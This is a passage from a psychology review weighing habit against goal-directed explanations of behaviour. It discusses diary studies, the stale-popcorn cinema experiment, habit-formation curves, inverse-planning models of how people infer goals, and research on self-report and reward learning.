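The diaries also show that people's minds were more often elsewhere during habitual acts. In the second study, students were thinking about something unrelated during 51 per cent of their habitual acts and 36 per cent of their other acts. In the first study, the figures were 60 and 29 per cent. The researchers defined related thoughts broadly, so if a student thought about getting back into shape while eating, they counted her as thinking about what she was doing. Students also said that habitual acts needed less attention and that they had thought less about them beforehand.

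Mazar (2022) describes 43 per cent of acts as ones that people repeat in the same place, typically while thinking about something else. But the study counted any act that people repeated in the same place, whatever they were thinking about. If they were thinking about something else during 51 per cent of these habitual acts, only about 22 per cent of all acts were both habitual and done while thinking about something else.

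We can't tell from either figure how many acts were habits in the strict sense, because nobody tested whether the students would have stopped once they no longer wanted the outcome. Thinking about something else during an act doesn't show that the act is a habit, since someone could decide at her front door to get coffee and then think about work on the way.

### Habitual and intended at the same time

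In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, people reported what they were doing, whether they had started it out of habit, whether they were carrying it out by habit, and whether they had intended to do it.

A person can start an act by habit, carry it out by habit, or both. A woman starts her walk to the café by habit if the front door and the hour are enough to prompt it. If she then takes the familiar turns without thinking, she also carries it out by habit. A man who decides one Sunday to drive to a town he has never visited starts the trip deliberately but still changes gear by habit.

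People started 65 per cent of the acts out of habit and carried out 88 per cent out of habit, while 76 per cent matched an intention. They started exercise out of habit more often than other activities, but carried it out that way less often. Perhaps people set off for a run at their usual time without much thought, and then have to pay attention to the running.

Habit started 65 per cent of acts, and 76 per cent of acts matched an intention. These percentages add up to 141, so at least 41 per cent of acts must have been both started by habit and intended. Most of the acts that habit started were therefore also things people meant to do. At most 24 per cent of all acts were started by habit but not intended, and at most 35 per cent were intended but not started by habit.

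We should expect this overlap if people form habits by repeatedly doing what they want. The overlap also means that we can't decide between the two explanations by counting habits. When an act is both habitual and intended, either the intention or the cue may have caused it. Many of the same acts will be included in both the 76 per cent that people can cite as evidence for goals and the 65 per cent that they can cite against them.

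### Asking people whether they act automatically

Estimates like Rebar's depend on how well people can judge their own habits. Many researchers use the Self-Report Habit Index, a 12-item questionnaire that asks people how far they agree that an act is, for example, something they "do without thinking". *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* warns that people may not be able to describe a process they aren't conscious of. It also points out that the questionnaire leaves out the cue, which is central to the definition of a habit. Someone who reaches for a cigarette automatically in a bar but never at her desk would not know how to answer.

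Whether an act counts as a habit can depend on how habit is measured. *Reflecting on non-reflective action* reports on people who commuted to university by public transport on an average of 4.7 days a week. Their commute scored 3.89 on the Self-Report Habit Index, just below the midpoint of its 1 to 7 scale. It scored above the midpoint on measures that combine how often people do something with how consistently they do it in the same place or at the same time. Both results could be right, because people may take the same train every day to get to lectures and still pay attention to which train they board.

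*The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* proposes a third definition, under which a habit is anything a person does regularly when it is possible. By this definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the light when leaving a room. The mass would not have counted as a habit in the hourly diaries. It would also be a weak habit under any rule in which each repetition strengthens the habit a little, because the person would have repeated it only 20 times in 20 years.

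A better test is what happens when habits and intentions conflict. *Towards parsimony in habit measurement* describes the prediction that as a habit grows stronger, a person's intentions should have less effect on what she does. If habitual acts are goal-directed acts that people perform often, intentions should affect them as much as they affect other acts.

### Stale popcorn at the cinema

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, created such a conflict by giving some people week-old popcorn. They recruited 98 people outside a campus cinema, supposedly for a study of personality and taste in films. Everyone got a bottle of water and a box of popcorn, either an hour or seven days old, and watched 15 minutes of trailers. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after. They also asked people how much they liked the popcorn and, to measure habit, how often they usually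 ate popcorn at the cinema. Another 60 people got the same popcorn while watching music videos in a campus meeting room.

In a second experiment, 89 people in the cinema ate popcorn from a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied. Some had to eat with their usual hand and the rest with their other hand. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the box people ate when the popcorn was fresh. The figures for weak, moderate and strong habits are estimates from a statistical model, not averages for separate groups.

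| Where and how people ate | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

In the first experiment, people with a weak habit ate far less popcorn in the cinema if it was stale, while people with a strong habit ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or not. People with a strong habit did eat less of the stale popcorn than the fresh when they sat in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

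In the cinema, people with strong habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale, but the gap of 10 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). Neal and colleagues conclude that these people ate equal amounts of both. The data don't quite show that, because with so few people the true gap could have been anywhere from about 23 points in favour of fresh popcorn to 4 points in favour of stale. The better evidence is that the gap depended on both habit and setting, an effect that was significant in each experiment (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03). This effect became weaker once the researchers took account of how much each person liked the popcorn (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13).

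Some people who kept pressing for a snack in the laboratory tests may still have liked it. That objection doesn't apply to this study, because people with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn about as much as everyone else did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the half of participants with stronger habits in the first experiment rated it 2.7, and the other half rated it 2.8.

Cached values don't explain the persistence well either. Unlike in an extinction test, each handful of stale popcorn gave people a new disappointing result, so a running estimate of reward should have fallen as they ate. If they kept eating anyway, the cinema more likely triggered the eating directly. However, a cached value could have fallen too slowly to make a difference in 15 minutes.

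Someone who thinks people pursue goals could reply that the habitual eaters wanted something other than good popcorn. They were more likely than others to describe eating it in broad terms, such as being part of the movie experience, and stale popcorn can be part of that too. In a pilot study, though, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. Wanting the full cinema experience also doesn't explain why changing hands made the habitual eaters fussier. Perhaps eating with the wrong hand is a nuisance that people put up with only for something they like. But then people with weak habits should have become fussier too, and they didn't, although they ate so little with that hand that there was hardly room for a difference.

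### Students who changed university

Moving house takes away many cues at once. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) followed 115 students transferring to Texas A&M University. About a month before the first semester, the students reported how often they exercised, watched television and read a newspaper, and in what settings. Four weeks into the semester, they reported this again, along with how strongly they now intended to do each activity.

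The researchers scored each habit by multiplying two ratings, each from 0 to 3, for how often the student had done the act and how stable its setting had been. A student who had exercised almost every day scored 9 if the place was usually the same and 3 if it rarely was.

Students with strong exercise habits kept them up after the move if they exercised in the same kind of place as before, such as at home or in a gym, but not if the place changed. Students with strong newspaper-reading habits kept them up if they did not switch between reading alone and reading with others. For students with weak habits, changes in place or company made no consistent difference.

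The study also shows when intentions mattered. Each number in the table is how much more often students did something (in roughly standard-deviation units) for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale. A number near zero means students did it about as often whether they intended to or not.

| Activity, and what stayed the same or changed | Strong habit, same | Strong habit, changed | Weak habit, same | Weak habit, changed |
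|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (the setting as the student saw it) | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Television (the place) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper (whether roommates read one) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Intentions made little difference to what students did if they had a strong habit and a setting much like the old one. Intentions had more effect on all the other students, including those with strong habits whose setting had changed. That last group had apparently kept their goals all along, and these began to guide their behaviour again once the old cues were gone.

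These are the study's clearest results, but it had others. It ran 12 analyses, covering four features of the setting for each of three activities. The expected pattern was significant in six and nearly significant in a seventh. Each analysis had two chances to show the pattern, so luck alone could have produced about one significant result, well short of six. But the researchers also tested other features of the setting, such as what students did just before the activity, and changes in these didn't disrupt habits. The researchers had no firm way to predict which features would be cues.

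The students weren't randomly assigned to new or familiar settings, so something else might have changed along with the setting. Wood and colleagues checked whether students had changed their minds about an activity when its setting changed, and whether students who wanted to break a habit had sought out settings that would help. Intentions did shift more in changed settings, but they shifted about as much for students with weak habits, whose behaviour was not disrupted, as for students with strong ones. Students with strong habits they didn't want were no more likely than others to end up in changed settings, except perhaps for exercise.

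Students with weak habits didn't consistently read less, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that some acts became harder. If a student's new roommates don't buy a newspaper, he has none to pick up at breakfast, and anyone who weighs effort against benefit will read less, whether his habit was strong or weak. The timing of the reports is harder to dismiss. Students reported their intentions and their behaviour in the same session, so someone who had stopped exercising may have played down her intention to exercise. That would make intentions seem to affect behaviour more than they did.

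Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. Wood and colleagues cite a study by Heatherton and Nichols in which people described attempts to change their lives. About 36 per cent of the successful attempts involved moving to a new place, compared with 13 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. Neal and colleagues describe an experiment in which habitual runners were shown words too briefly to notice. Words for the places where they ran, such as "forest", brought running to mind, but words for their goals in running did not. The experiment measured only what came to mind, not whether anyone went for a run.

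### How a habit grows

*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) followed people as they developed new habits, whereas both field studies began with habits people already had. The researchers asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy that they didn't already do and to do it every day for 12 weeks at the same point in their daily routine. For example, they might eat a piece of fruit with lunch or run for 15 minutes before dinner. Every day, the volunteers were supposed to log on to a website, report whether they had done it, and answer seven questions about how automatic it felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42.

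For each person, the researchers fitted a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

y = a − b e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the level at which the score settles, b is how far it rises from its starting point, and c is how fast it rises. The median values were 35 for a, 30 for b and 0.042 for c. A person with these values would start at 5 and reach about 15 after ten days, 26 after 30 days and 33 after 66 days.

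The score never quite reaches its final level on this curve, so Lally and colleagues worked out when each person would reach 95 per cent of that level. The median was 66 days. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, advised readers who want to form a habit to be "prepared for the long haul" and remember this figure.

But 66 days is a poor guide for any one person. The times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and half of them fell between 39 and 102. The study lasted only 84 days, so any longer times are projections from the curve. The times also come from just 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. The curve didn't describe the other 43 people's scores well, and eight of them had scores that didn't rise at all. Many of the 43 had done the act less consistently. People who chose exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 65 for eating and 59 for drinking,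 but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real.

Missing one day weakened habits only slightly. When people skipped a day after doing the behavior three days in a row, their score fell by an average of 0.29 points and usually recovered once they resumed. The value-free rule also predicts a small loss. With a learning rate of 0.04, one missed day would lower a habit's strength from 0.50 to 0.48.

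That rule also produces a curve of the same shape as Lally's, and a learning rate of about 0.04 matches the median value of c. But the cached-value rule produces the same shape when every repetition brings the same reward, so the shape fits equally well with people forming habits through repetition or through reward.

Lally and colleagues paid the volunteers £30 for taking part, whether or not they formed a habit, and gave no reward for doing the act itself. They conclude that a habit can form without outside rewards. This counts against the view of earlier behaviourists that every habit needs reinforcement, if reinforcement means something an outsider can see. But the volunteers had picked things they wanted to do, and may have felt pleased with themselves each time. The researchers didn't measure that feeling, so the study can't show whether it mattered.

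It also depends entirely on people's own sense of acting automatically. Lally and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may reflect an act that is automatic but still tied to a goal, and they ran no devaluation test, which could have shown whether the act still depended on one.

All the volunteers began with a goal, and their habits developed from acting on it. People may also unlearn habits at very different speeds. *From daily diaries to flexible curves*, which reports a randomised trial on breaking snacking habits, says that "no two people change alike".

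### Paying people and then stopping

To find out whether reward strengthens a habit in daily life, researchers have to vary the reward. Suppose a gym pays a woman for each visit and, after 20 visits, tells her the payments have ended. A visit is worth 0.4 to her without the money and 1 with it, and an evening at home is worth 0.6. The learning rate is 0.1, as in the café example, and she chooses whichever option has the higher value.

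If she plans, she goes while the gym pays her and stays at home as soon as she hears that the payments have stopped. If she relies on cached values, and the gym's value was 0.4 before the payments, it rises to 0.93 after the 20 paid visits. It then falls over ten unpaid visits, after which she stays at home. If a value-free habit or the plain form of direct strengthening controls her visits, she keeps going.

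How long a woman keeps exercising after she is no longer paid to would be informative, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism. Someone who acts on her goals might also continue for years if the paid visits taught her that she enjoys exercise, or made her fit enough to find it easier. Payment would then have changed what she wants or believes, and she would still be going for the sake of an outcome. If she stops at once, a habit may still have been forming, but one too weak to keep her going. Payment may also have made exercise feel like a chore, which would hide any strengthening of the habit.

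A trial could separate some of these possibilities by randomly assigning people to two groups that visit the gym equally often and paying only one group for each visit. The paid group should keep going longer afterwards if reward builds the habit, but about as long as the unpaid group if repetition does. The researchers would also need to ask people how much they now enjoy the gym, and then move it across town. People who go out of habit should be the most likely to stop, as the transfer students did, while those who go because they have come to enjoy it should continue at the new location.

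## How people explain their own and others' actions

Instead of moving the gym, the researchers could ask people why they go. Most would probably name a goal, such as getting fit. But if we see goals in everything that moves, including ourselves, their answers may tell us little about what gets them to the gym. Alexander made a similar claim when he wrote that we find goals in ourselves with the same machinery we use on other people. Psychologists have studied both how we explain other people's actions and how we explain our own.

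### Seeing goals in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published a study of how people see simple moving shapes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) write in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* that animations of this kind give adults a strong impression of agents with minds, even when an experimenter tells them not to interpret the shapes that way. The shapes have no goals, so the impression that something has a goal is not good evidence that it does.

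The tendency appears in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, in which six-month-old infants treated simple human movements as aimed at a goal and expected the person to keep pursuing it. Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues found that infants aged six to twelve months have similar expectations about two-dimensional shapes. For example, if a shape has been going round a wall to reach a ball and the wall disappears, an infant should expect the shape to go straight to the ball.

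Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants use only the surroundings, the movement and the place it leads to, and can work out any one of these from the other two. Infants could do this without any idea of wanting or believing. By the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to people. Liu and Spelke (2017) write that children do so by assuming that people have planned their actions to get the most value.

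People explain actions by goals so easily because they start doing so early in life. These explanations may still be right, just as most of the faces people see are real even though they sometimes see faces in clouds.

### Working backwards from a path to a goal

Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer infers a goal by asking which goal would make the path she has seen an efficient one. They call this inverse planning, because a planner starts with a goal and works out a path. In Bayesian form, the rule is

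P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that someone with this goal would take this path. The second is how likely the goal seemed before she moved.

Suppose a woman may be heading for a café or a pharmacy, and both seem equally likely. A large building stands in her way, with a passage through it. Going round the building takes two minutes longer than the passage if she wants the café, and two minutes less if she wants the pharmacy. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually take the efficient option but sometimes don't. For a choice between two routes, their assumption gives

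P(longer route) = 1 / (1 + e^(βd))

Here d is the difference in minutes and β measures how reliably she chooses the shorter route. With β at 0.7, she takes the longer route about 20 per cent of the time. If she goes round the building, the café's score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the pharmacy's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability that she wants the pharmacy is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the passage had been locked, she would have gone round in either case, and the observer would have learned nothing from her route about which one she wanted.

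To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot, representing an alien, moving through small mazes with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a solid wall, they were undecided between the two goals on the far side. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, they gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap led to more directly.

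The best version of the inverse planning model, in which an agent occasionally changes its goal, correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. But a crude rule, that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule did badly mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path favoured one. In some of those cases, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule predicted about the same rating for both. People could therefore have used the crude rule most of the time, and the evidence for inverse planning comes from a small part of the data.

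Inverse planning is a better method than the one Alexander's onlooker used, because the observer considers what the agent would have done in different surroundings. But the probabilities she assigns to the possible explanations have to add up to 1, so if she considers only goals, she will always settle on one, however badly it fits. To conclude that an action had no goal behind it, she also has to consider explanations that don't involve goals.

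### When people expect a habit

Observers can also explain an action by habit. Suppose a shortcut opens on the woman's way to work and she still takes the old route. The probability of this might be 0.1 if she plans and knows about the shortcut, and 0.9 if she acts from habit. An observer who first thought habit 20 per cent likely should now put it at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind can closely match people's inferences about one another's habits, beliefs and preferences.

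In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Samuel Gershman, Tobias Gerstenberg, Chris Baker and Fiery Cushman tested when people think of habit. They showed 264 people a map on which a character took the shortest route home either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94 per cent of people predicted that the character would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86 per cent did. Many people thought of habit only after the character took the old route instead. Asked to explain why, 43 per cent of those who had seen two trips, and 57 per cent of those who had seen eight, used words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot".

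People who take a familiar route despite a shortcut on the map may have thought of the shortcut too late. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison between mazes and maps is rough, since someone inside a maze can miss an opening that is obvious on a map.

When researchers told 51 people that a commuter called Bob might form a habit, they thought him more likely to keep to his old route the more days he had travelled it. Another 33 people answered the same questions with no mention of habit, and the number of days had no clear effect on their answers. People also infer preferences from repetition. One participant in *Theory of mind on demand* concluded that a best friend preferred blonde women because "All his girlfriends were blonde".

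People thought of habit without a hint when the story was about a door knob instead of a route. In this story, a man starting a new job hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In the second case, people leaned slightly towards predicting that he would turn it counter-clockwise despite the warning.

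In another version, people also learned how he approached the door. If his knobs at home turned counter-clockwise, the average was 33 when he was late and acted at once, and 64 when he had plenty of time and hesitated. In a third version, people expected more mistakes when he had a lot on his mind. Their predictions agree with the experiments in which volunteers fell back on old responses when they had too little time to prepare.

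The researchers then told 41 people that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. Each person chose one of three explanations, once for each kind of knob at home.

| Explanation chosen | Knobs at home turn counter-clockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
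| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

These choices are evidence against the idea that people describe everything others do as the pursuit of goals. The researchers supplied the three explanations, but people chose among them based on what the man was used to doing.

People also blamed him less if he was used to turning knobs that way, with an average rating of 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 69 if he wasn't. Another 40 people both explained the mistake and rated the blame, and those who put it down to habit blamed him less than those who called it an accident. Gershman and colleagues suggest that an accident may seem easier to prevent because he had no old habit to overcome. Anglo-American law is less lenient and generally treats harm done out of habit as voluntary.

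### Training a dog to stay on the path

People also reveal their ideas about behaviour when they try to change it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without going into the garden. Each dog took one step, and the trainer responded with a mild shock, scolding, praise or up to several treats, which the researchers coded on a scale from −1 to 1.

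A dog that sought the most reward over time could take advantage of a careless trainer. Suppose it follows the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to where it started, six steps in all. If it loses half a point on each of two steps and gains half a point on each of the other four, every lap earns it 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. The dog would get more reward by continuing to walk in circles than by going into the house.

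Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave feedback that added up to a net reward for walking this loop, averaging 1.2 points a lap. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight days of a game. On the last day, 24 of them still rewarded the loop overall, though rewards for correct steps had become smaller as the dog improved.

Ho and colleagues conclude that most people don't expect a learner to maximise reward. They think trainers use a treat to tell the dog that its last step was right, and that trainers expect the dog to want to do the right thing. The shrinking rewards fit this idea, since a dog that already knows the way needs less feedback.

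But the trainers might have thought of a treat as strengthening the step just before it, as the law of effect describes. A dog that learned this way would also have reached the house if its trainer rewarded each correct step and punished each wrong one, because it would never add up the rewards for a whole lap. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, the two kinds of learner behave differently only if the dog cares enough about later rewards. Nearly all the trainers said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises afterwards, but they may not have thought about what that implied for their training.

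Another 17 of the first 39 trainers fitted neither account well, because they rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. So the experiments are good evidence that trainers don't plan for a dog that seeks the most reward, but weaker evidence that they use praise as a message.

### Asking people about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the review that Alexander relied on, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgments and choices. According to the review, a person may not notice what influenced her, may not notice her own response, or may notice both without realising that the first affected the second. The customers who favoured the right-hand garment made the third kind of mistake. They could see where it hung and knew they had picked it, but didn't realise that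 its position had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly have caused them, using theories they already hold about behaviour, rather than by observing the actual cause. If they are right, an outsider who knows the circumstances should often give the same explanation and make the same mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the evidence is consistent with "the most pessimistic view" of how accurately people can report on their cognitive processes (quoted in Hurlburt, 1990, *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*). Critics soon replied that the evidence didn't support so strong a claim. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people can't report on, so it was unclear what would count as a correct report. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong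 statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have access to the reasons for their judgments.

An experiment can show an average effect without showing why any one person acted. Suppose 50 out of 100 people agree to help a stranger in silence, and 60 out of 100 agree when pleasant music is playing. Afterwards, all 60 say they helped because the stranger looked in need and that the music had no effect on them. They are wrong as a group, because the music produced ten extra helpers. But if the music put nobody off, 50 of the 60 would have helped anyway, and those 50 may be right. None of the 60 can compare the two conditions, because each experienced only one.

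When people speak also matters. In the wider dispute, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as evidence against Nisbett and Wilson. What someone says while still working on a problem is different from what she answers when an experimenter questions her later. A customer who explains his choice after making it has had the chance to make up a reason, but a woman who says at her front door that she is going out for coffee has nothing to explain yet. We can also check what she said by seeing whether she turns back when a neighbour tells her the café is closed.

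Even when someone's explanation of their actions is made up, they may still have been pursuing a goal. A shopper could be wrong about the reason for each small choice and still have gone out to buy a coat.

### Coffee, tiredness and the wrong key

If people explain themselves with ready-made theories that favour moods and feelings, they should give habit too little credit. Mazar and Wood (2022) tested this in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. They first asked American college students what led them to drink coffee. The students thought tiredness was about twice as important as habit, according to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*. The researchers then recorded the coffee drinking and tiredness of 112 students in daily life, every two hours for a week, and found that habit influenced coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

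The students were indeed somewhat more likely to drink coffee when tired, according to CNN's (2022) account of the study. But they misjudged how much tiredness mattered compared with habit.

Comparing what people call important with what predicts their behaviour is also difficult. For example, a student might be exhausted every morning and always drink coffee, but would skip it if she slept well. Because her tiredness never varies, a week of records would show no connection between the two, even though she drinks coffee because she is tired.

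Mazar and Wood measured habit by asking the students how often they drank coffee in a given setting and how automatic it felt. This measure also has a problem because, as with the hourly diaries, someone who plans to have the same coffee every morning will report drinking it often.

The other study avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the practice. They had 809 adults recall a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, to influence their mood, and then repeatedly press a left-hand or a right-hand key. Next they asked people to help by doing extra trials, and people answered yes or no with the same two keys. Those who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both keys equally. Yet people were more inclined to credit their mood than their practice, though mood had far less to do with their answers.

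People still made the mistake when offered a reward for accuracy, so it probably didn't come only from careless or flattering answers. They also made it when explaining someone else's behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts. This supports Alexander's suggestion that we explain ourselves much as we explain others.

It gives less support to his claim that the goals themselves are fictions. Practice may have swayed people who had little preference, or made some of them press "no" when they meant "yes". Those who firmly wanted to leave could have refused with either key. Mood is also a poor substitute for a goal in explaining what people do. A woman in a good mood may still refuse because she has a train to catch, and she would be right to give that as her reason.

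## Evidence that goals and beliefs decide what reward does

The strongest case for goals starts from the fact that people can value the same outcome differently. An experimenter's thanks might delight someone who had hoped to be useful, but a woman who refuses to do extra trials because she has a train to catch wouldn't care much about them. If what counts as a reward depends on a person's goals, and what she learns from it depends on what she believes earned it, then reward alone can't explain her behaviour.

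### Can reward teach people without their knowing it?

The law of effect doesn't require the learner to know what earned the reward. In the 1950s, psychologists used verbal conditioning to test it on people. In a typical experiment, a person said words aloud and the experimenter murmured approval after one kind, such as plural nouns, without explaining why. If the person then said more plural nouns, the approval seemed to have strengthened that response.

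Others applied the same idea to movements. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* reports that people behave much like laboratory animals when treated the same way, and suggests that this may justify applying conditioning principles directly to some human behaviour.

But the people who learned may have worked out what the experimenter wanted. In *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, Brewer (1972) sent his department a draft of the review he published in 1974, which argued that there was no convincing evidence for conditioning in adult humans. He claimed that only people's awareness and expectations could explain the traditional results. If he is right, the experimenter's murmur is a clue to what he wants. Once a woman understands it, she will say more plurals if she wants to please him and fewer if she wants to annoy him.

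Awareness is hard to measure, however. Suppose an experimenter shows approval whenever a woman says a plural word. She decides that he likes fruit and says "apples, pears, oranges", which earns approval every time. When he later asks her for the rule, she says "fruit", and he records that she learned without awareness, although she was acting on a belief that worked.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because she might start saying more plurals automatically, notice this, and only then work out the rule. To rule this out, researchers have to change what people know. In eyeblink experiments, a picture signals a puff of air to the eye, and people who learn the connection blink before the puff arrives. Many people who attended to the picture but didn't notice the connection failed to learn to blink early. Telling people about the connection greatly increased both their awareness and their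 blinking, which suggests that the knowledge helped to produce the learning.

Other evidence suggests that people can learn without being aware of the connection. In one set of experiments, people learned from a signal they couldn't consciously see, provided the next event followed very quickly. When the signal was visible and the gap was longer, only people who were aware of the connection learned it. Bulgarella argued that earlier studies had used rewards too weak to work without awareness. With stronger rewards, people classed as unaware did about as well on a recall test as people classed as aware, and both did better than a control group. But that classification came from an interview after the learning, so it may have missed partly correct beliefs like the one about fruit.

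The findings on hidden signals count against the strongest form of Brewer's claim. But they concern Pavlovian responses, and people might still need awareness to learn an action from reward. A stricter test would flash one of two hidden cues before each trial. Pressing a key would win money after one cue and lose money after the other. If people learned to press after the winning cue even though they couldn't tell the cues apart, reward would have taught them an action without their knowing the rule.

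This evidence doesn't rule out value-free habits. Mazar and Wood's key-pressing experiment suggests that repetition can influence people without their realising it, even if reward usually works through what they notice.

### Learning from an instruction

Instructions can change what people do before they have learned anything from reward. The students who read that gold would now cost them money stopped pressing for it, although they had never lost money that way. In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel cites evidence that an instruction can even create an automatic response. A person who reads that she should press the left key when she sees green forms a link between green and that key without practice or reward, and seeing green can then prompt the press.

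People may also keep following an instruction after the payoffs change. This can look like blind obedience, but it can also be reasonable. Suppose a friend tells a woman that the left-hand machine in an arcade pays out on 80 per cent of plays. She already knows that the right-hand machine pays out on 60 per cent. The left machine used to be that good but now pays out on only 40 per cent. If she trusts her friend as much as she would trust 20 plays of her own, her estimate for the left machine after n plays is, on average,

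(16 + 0.4n) / (20 + n)

This falls to 0.6 after 20 plays, so she has reason to stay with the left machine until then. If she gave her friend's word the weight of only two plays, she would have reason to switch after two. Continuing to play the left machine after saying that the right one pays more would be better evidence that the instruction itself controls her behaviour.

Behaviourists call following instructions rule-governed behaviour and explain it by its past consequences. A child who does as her parents say often gets praise and avoids getting hurt, so she learns to follow instructions in general. A new instruction then works as a cue, much as a light does for a trained rat. On this account, people may keep following a bad instruction because a lifetime of rewarded obedience outweighs a few recent losses. Likewise, they might listen to a pharmacist and ignore a stranger because following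 their advice has had different results.

The account works less well for statements that don't tell anyone what to do. Suppose three people hear on the radio that a bridge is closed to traffic. A driver who has to cross the river takes another road, a photographer who wants a picture of an empty bridge heads there, and someone with no reason to go out stays at home. All three may believe the radio because of past reward, but what each does next depends on what they want. The same is true of the smoker who quits after his doctor's warning, since a man who didn't care about his health wouldn't quit because of it.

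### Making a picture worth getting

An experimenter can also turn a meaningless picture into something people try to get. Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, describe a 2022 experiment by McDougle and colleagues in which some feedback came as points and some as abstract patterns. Before each choice, the researchers labelled one pattern as the goal. Brain regions involved in dopamine signalling responded similarly to points and goal patterns. The reward signal was more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active while the person took in the goal. However, people learned less well from patterns than from points.

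Molinaro and Collins repeated the comparison with a simpler task and no brain scans. As in the task Collins used to study memory and habit, participants learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures in a block. In some blocks, a right answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, two patterns labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal" appeared before each picture. After a right answer, participants saw the goal pattern again, and after a wrong answer, they saw the nongoal pattern, this time without labels. The patterns changed on every trial for one set of participants and stayed the same throughout for the other.

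| Feedback | Patterns changed every trial (90 people) | Patterns stayed the same (93 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 79% correct | 79% correct |
| Goal patterns | 65% correct | 76% correct |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, so people learned from the patterns. When the patterns changed on every trial, each had been a goal for only a few seconds. No earlier reward could have given it a stored value, so only the label made it worth getting.

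A defender of reinforcement can reply that the pattern gained its value from the word "goal", which people have long associated with reward. But this could happen only if people kept in mind which pattern they were now supposed to get. Explaining what counted as a reward therefore requires a representation of the outcome they were trying to bring about.

It is less clear that people found the patterns rewarding. A goal pattern also tells them that they pressed the right key, and they could remember the key without enjoying the pattern. This is plausible because people relied heavily on memory to learn Collins's other task. The dopamine signals don't show that the patterns were rewarding, because in rats dopamine also follows errors in predicting neutral cues. People rated how rewarding it felt to get a goal pattern at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than their rating for points. Those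 who saw the same two patterns throughout had no preference at first, but came to like the goal pattern more.

### Turning a goal into a simple rule

New goals are harder to learn from than points. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) propose that this is because holding a goal in mind uses short-term memory that people also need for learning the keys. If the goals have something in common, people can replace them with a simple rule, such as "purple is good". With practice, they can store this rule in long-term memory and apply it without effort. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome, and the researchers call this simple rule a compressed reward function.

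In their first experiment, 54 people learned from one, two, three or four pairs of patterns in different blocks. Only one pair mattered on each trial, so people never had to hold more than one goal in mind. Even so, they chose the right key less often in blocks with more pairs. They were just as good at recognising the goal pattern when it appeared, so they hadn't simply forgotten the goal.

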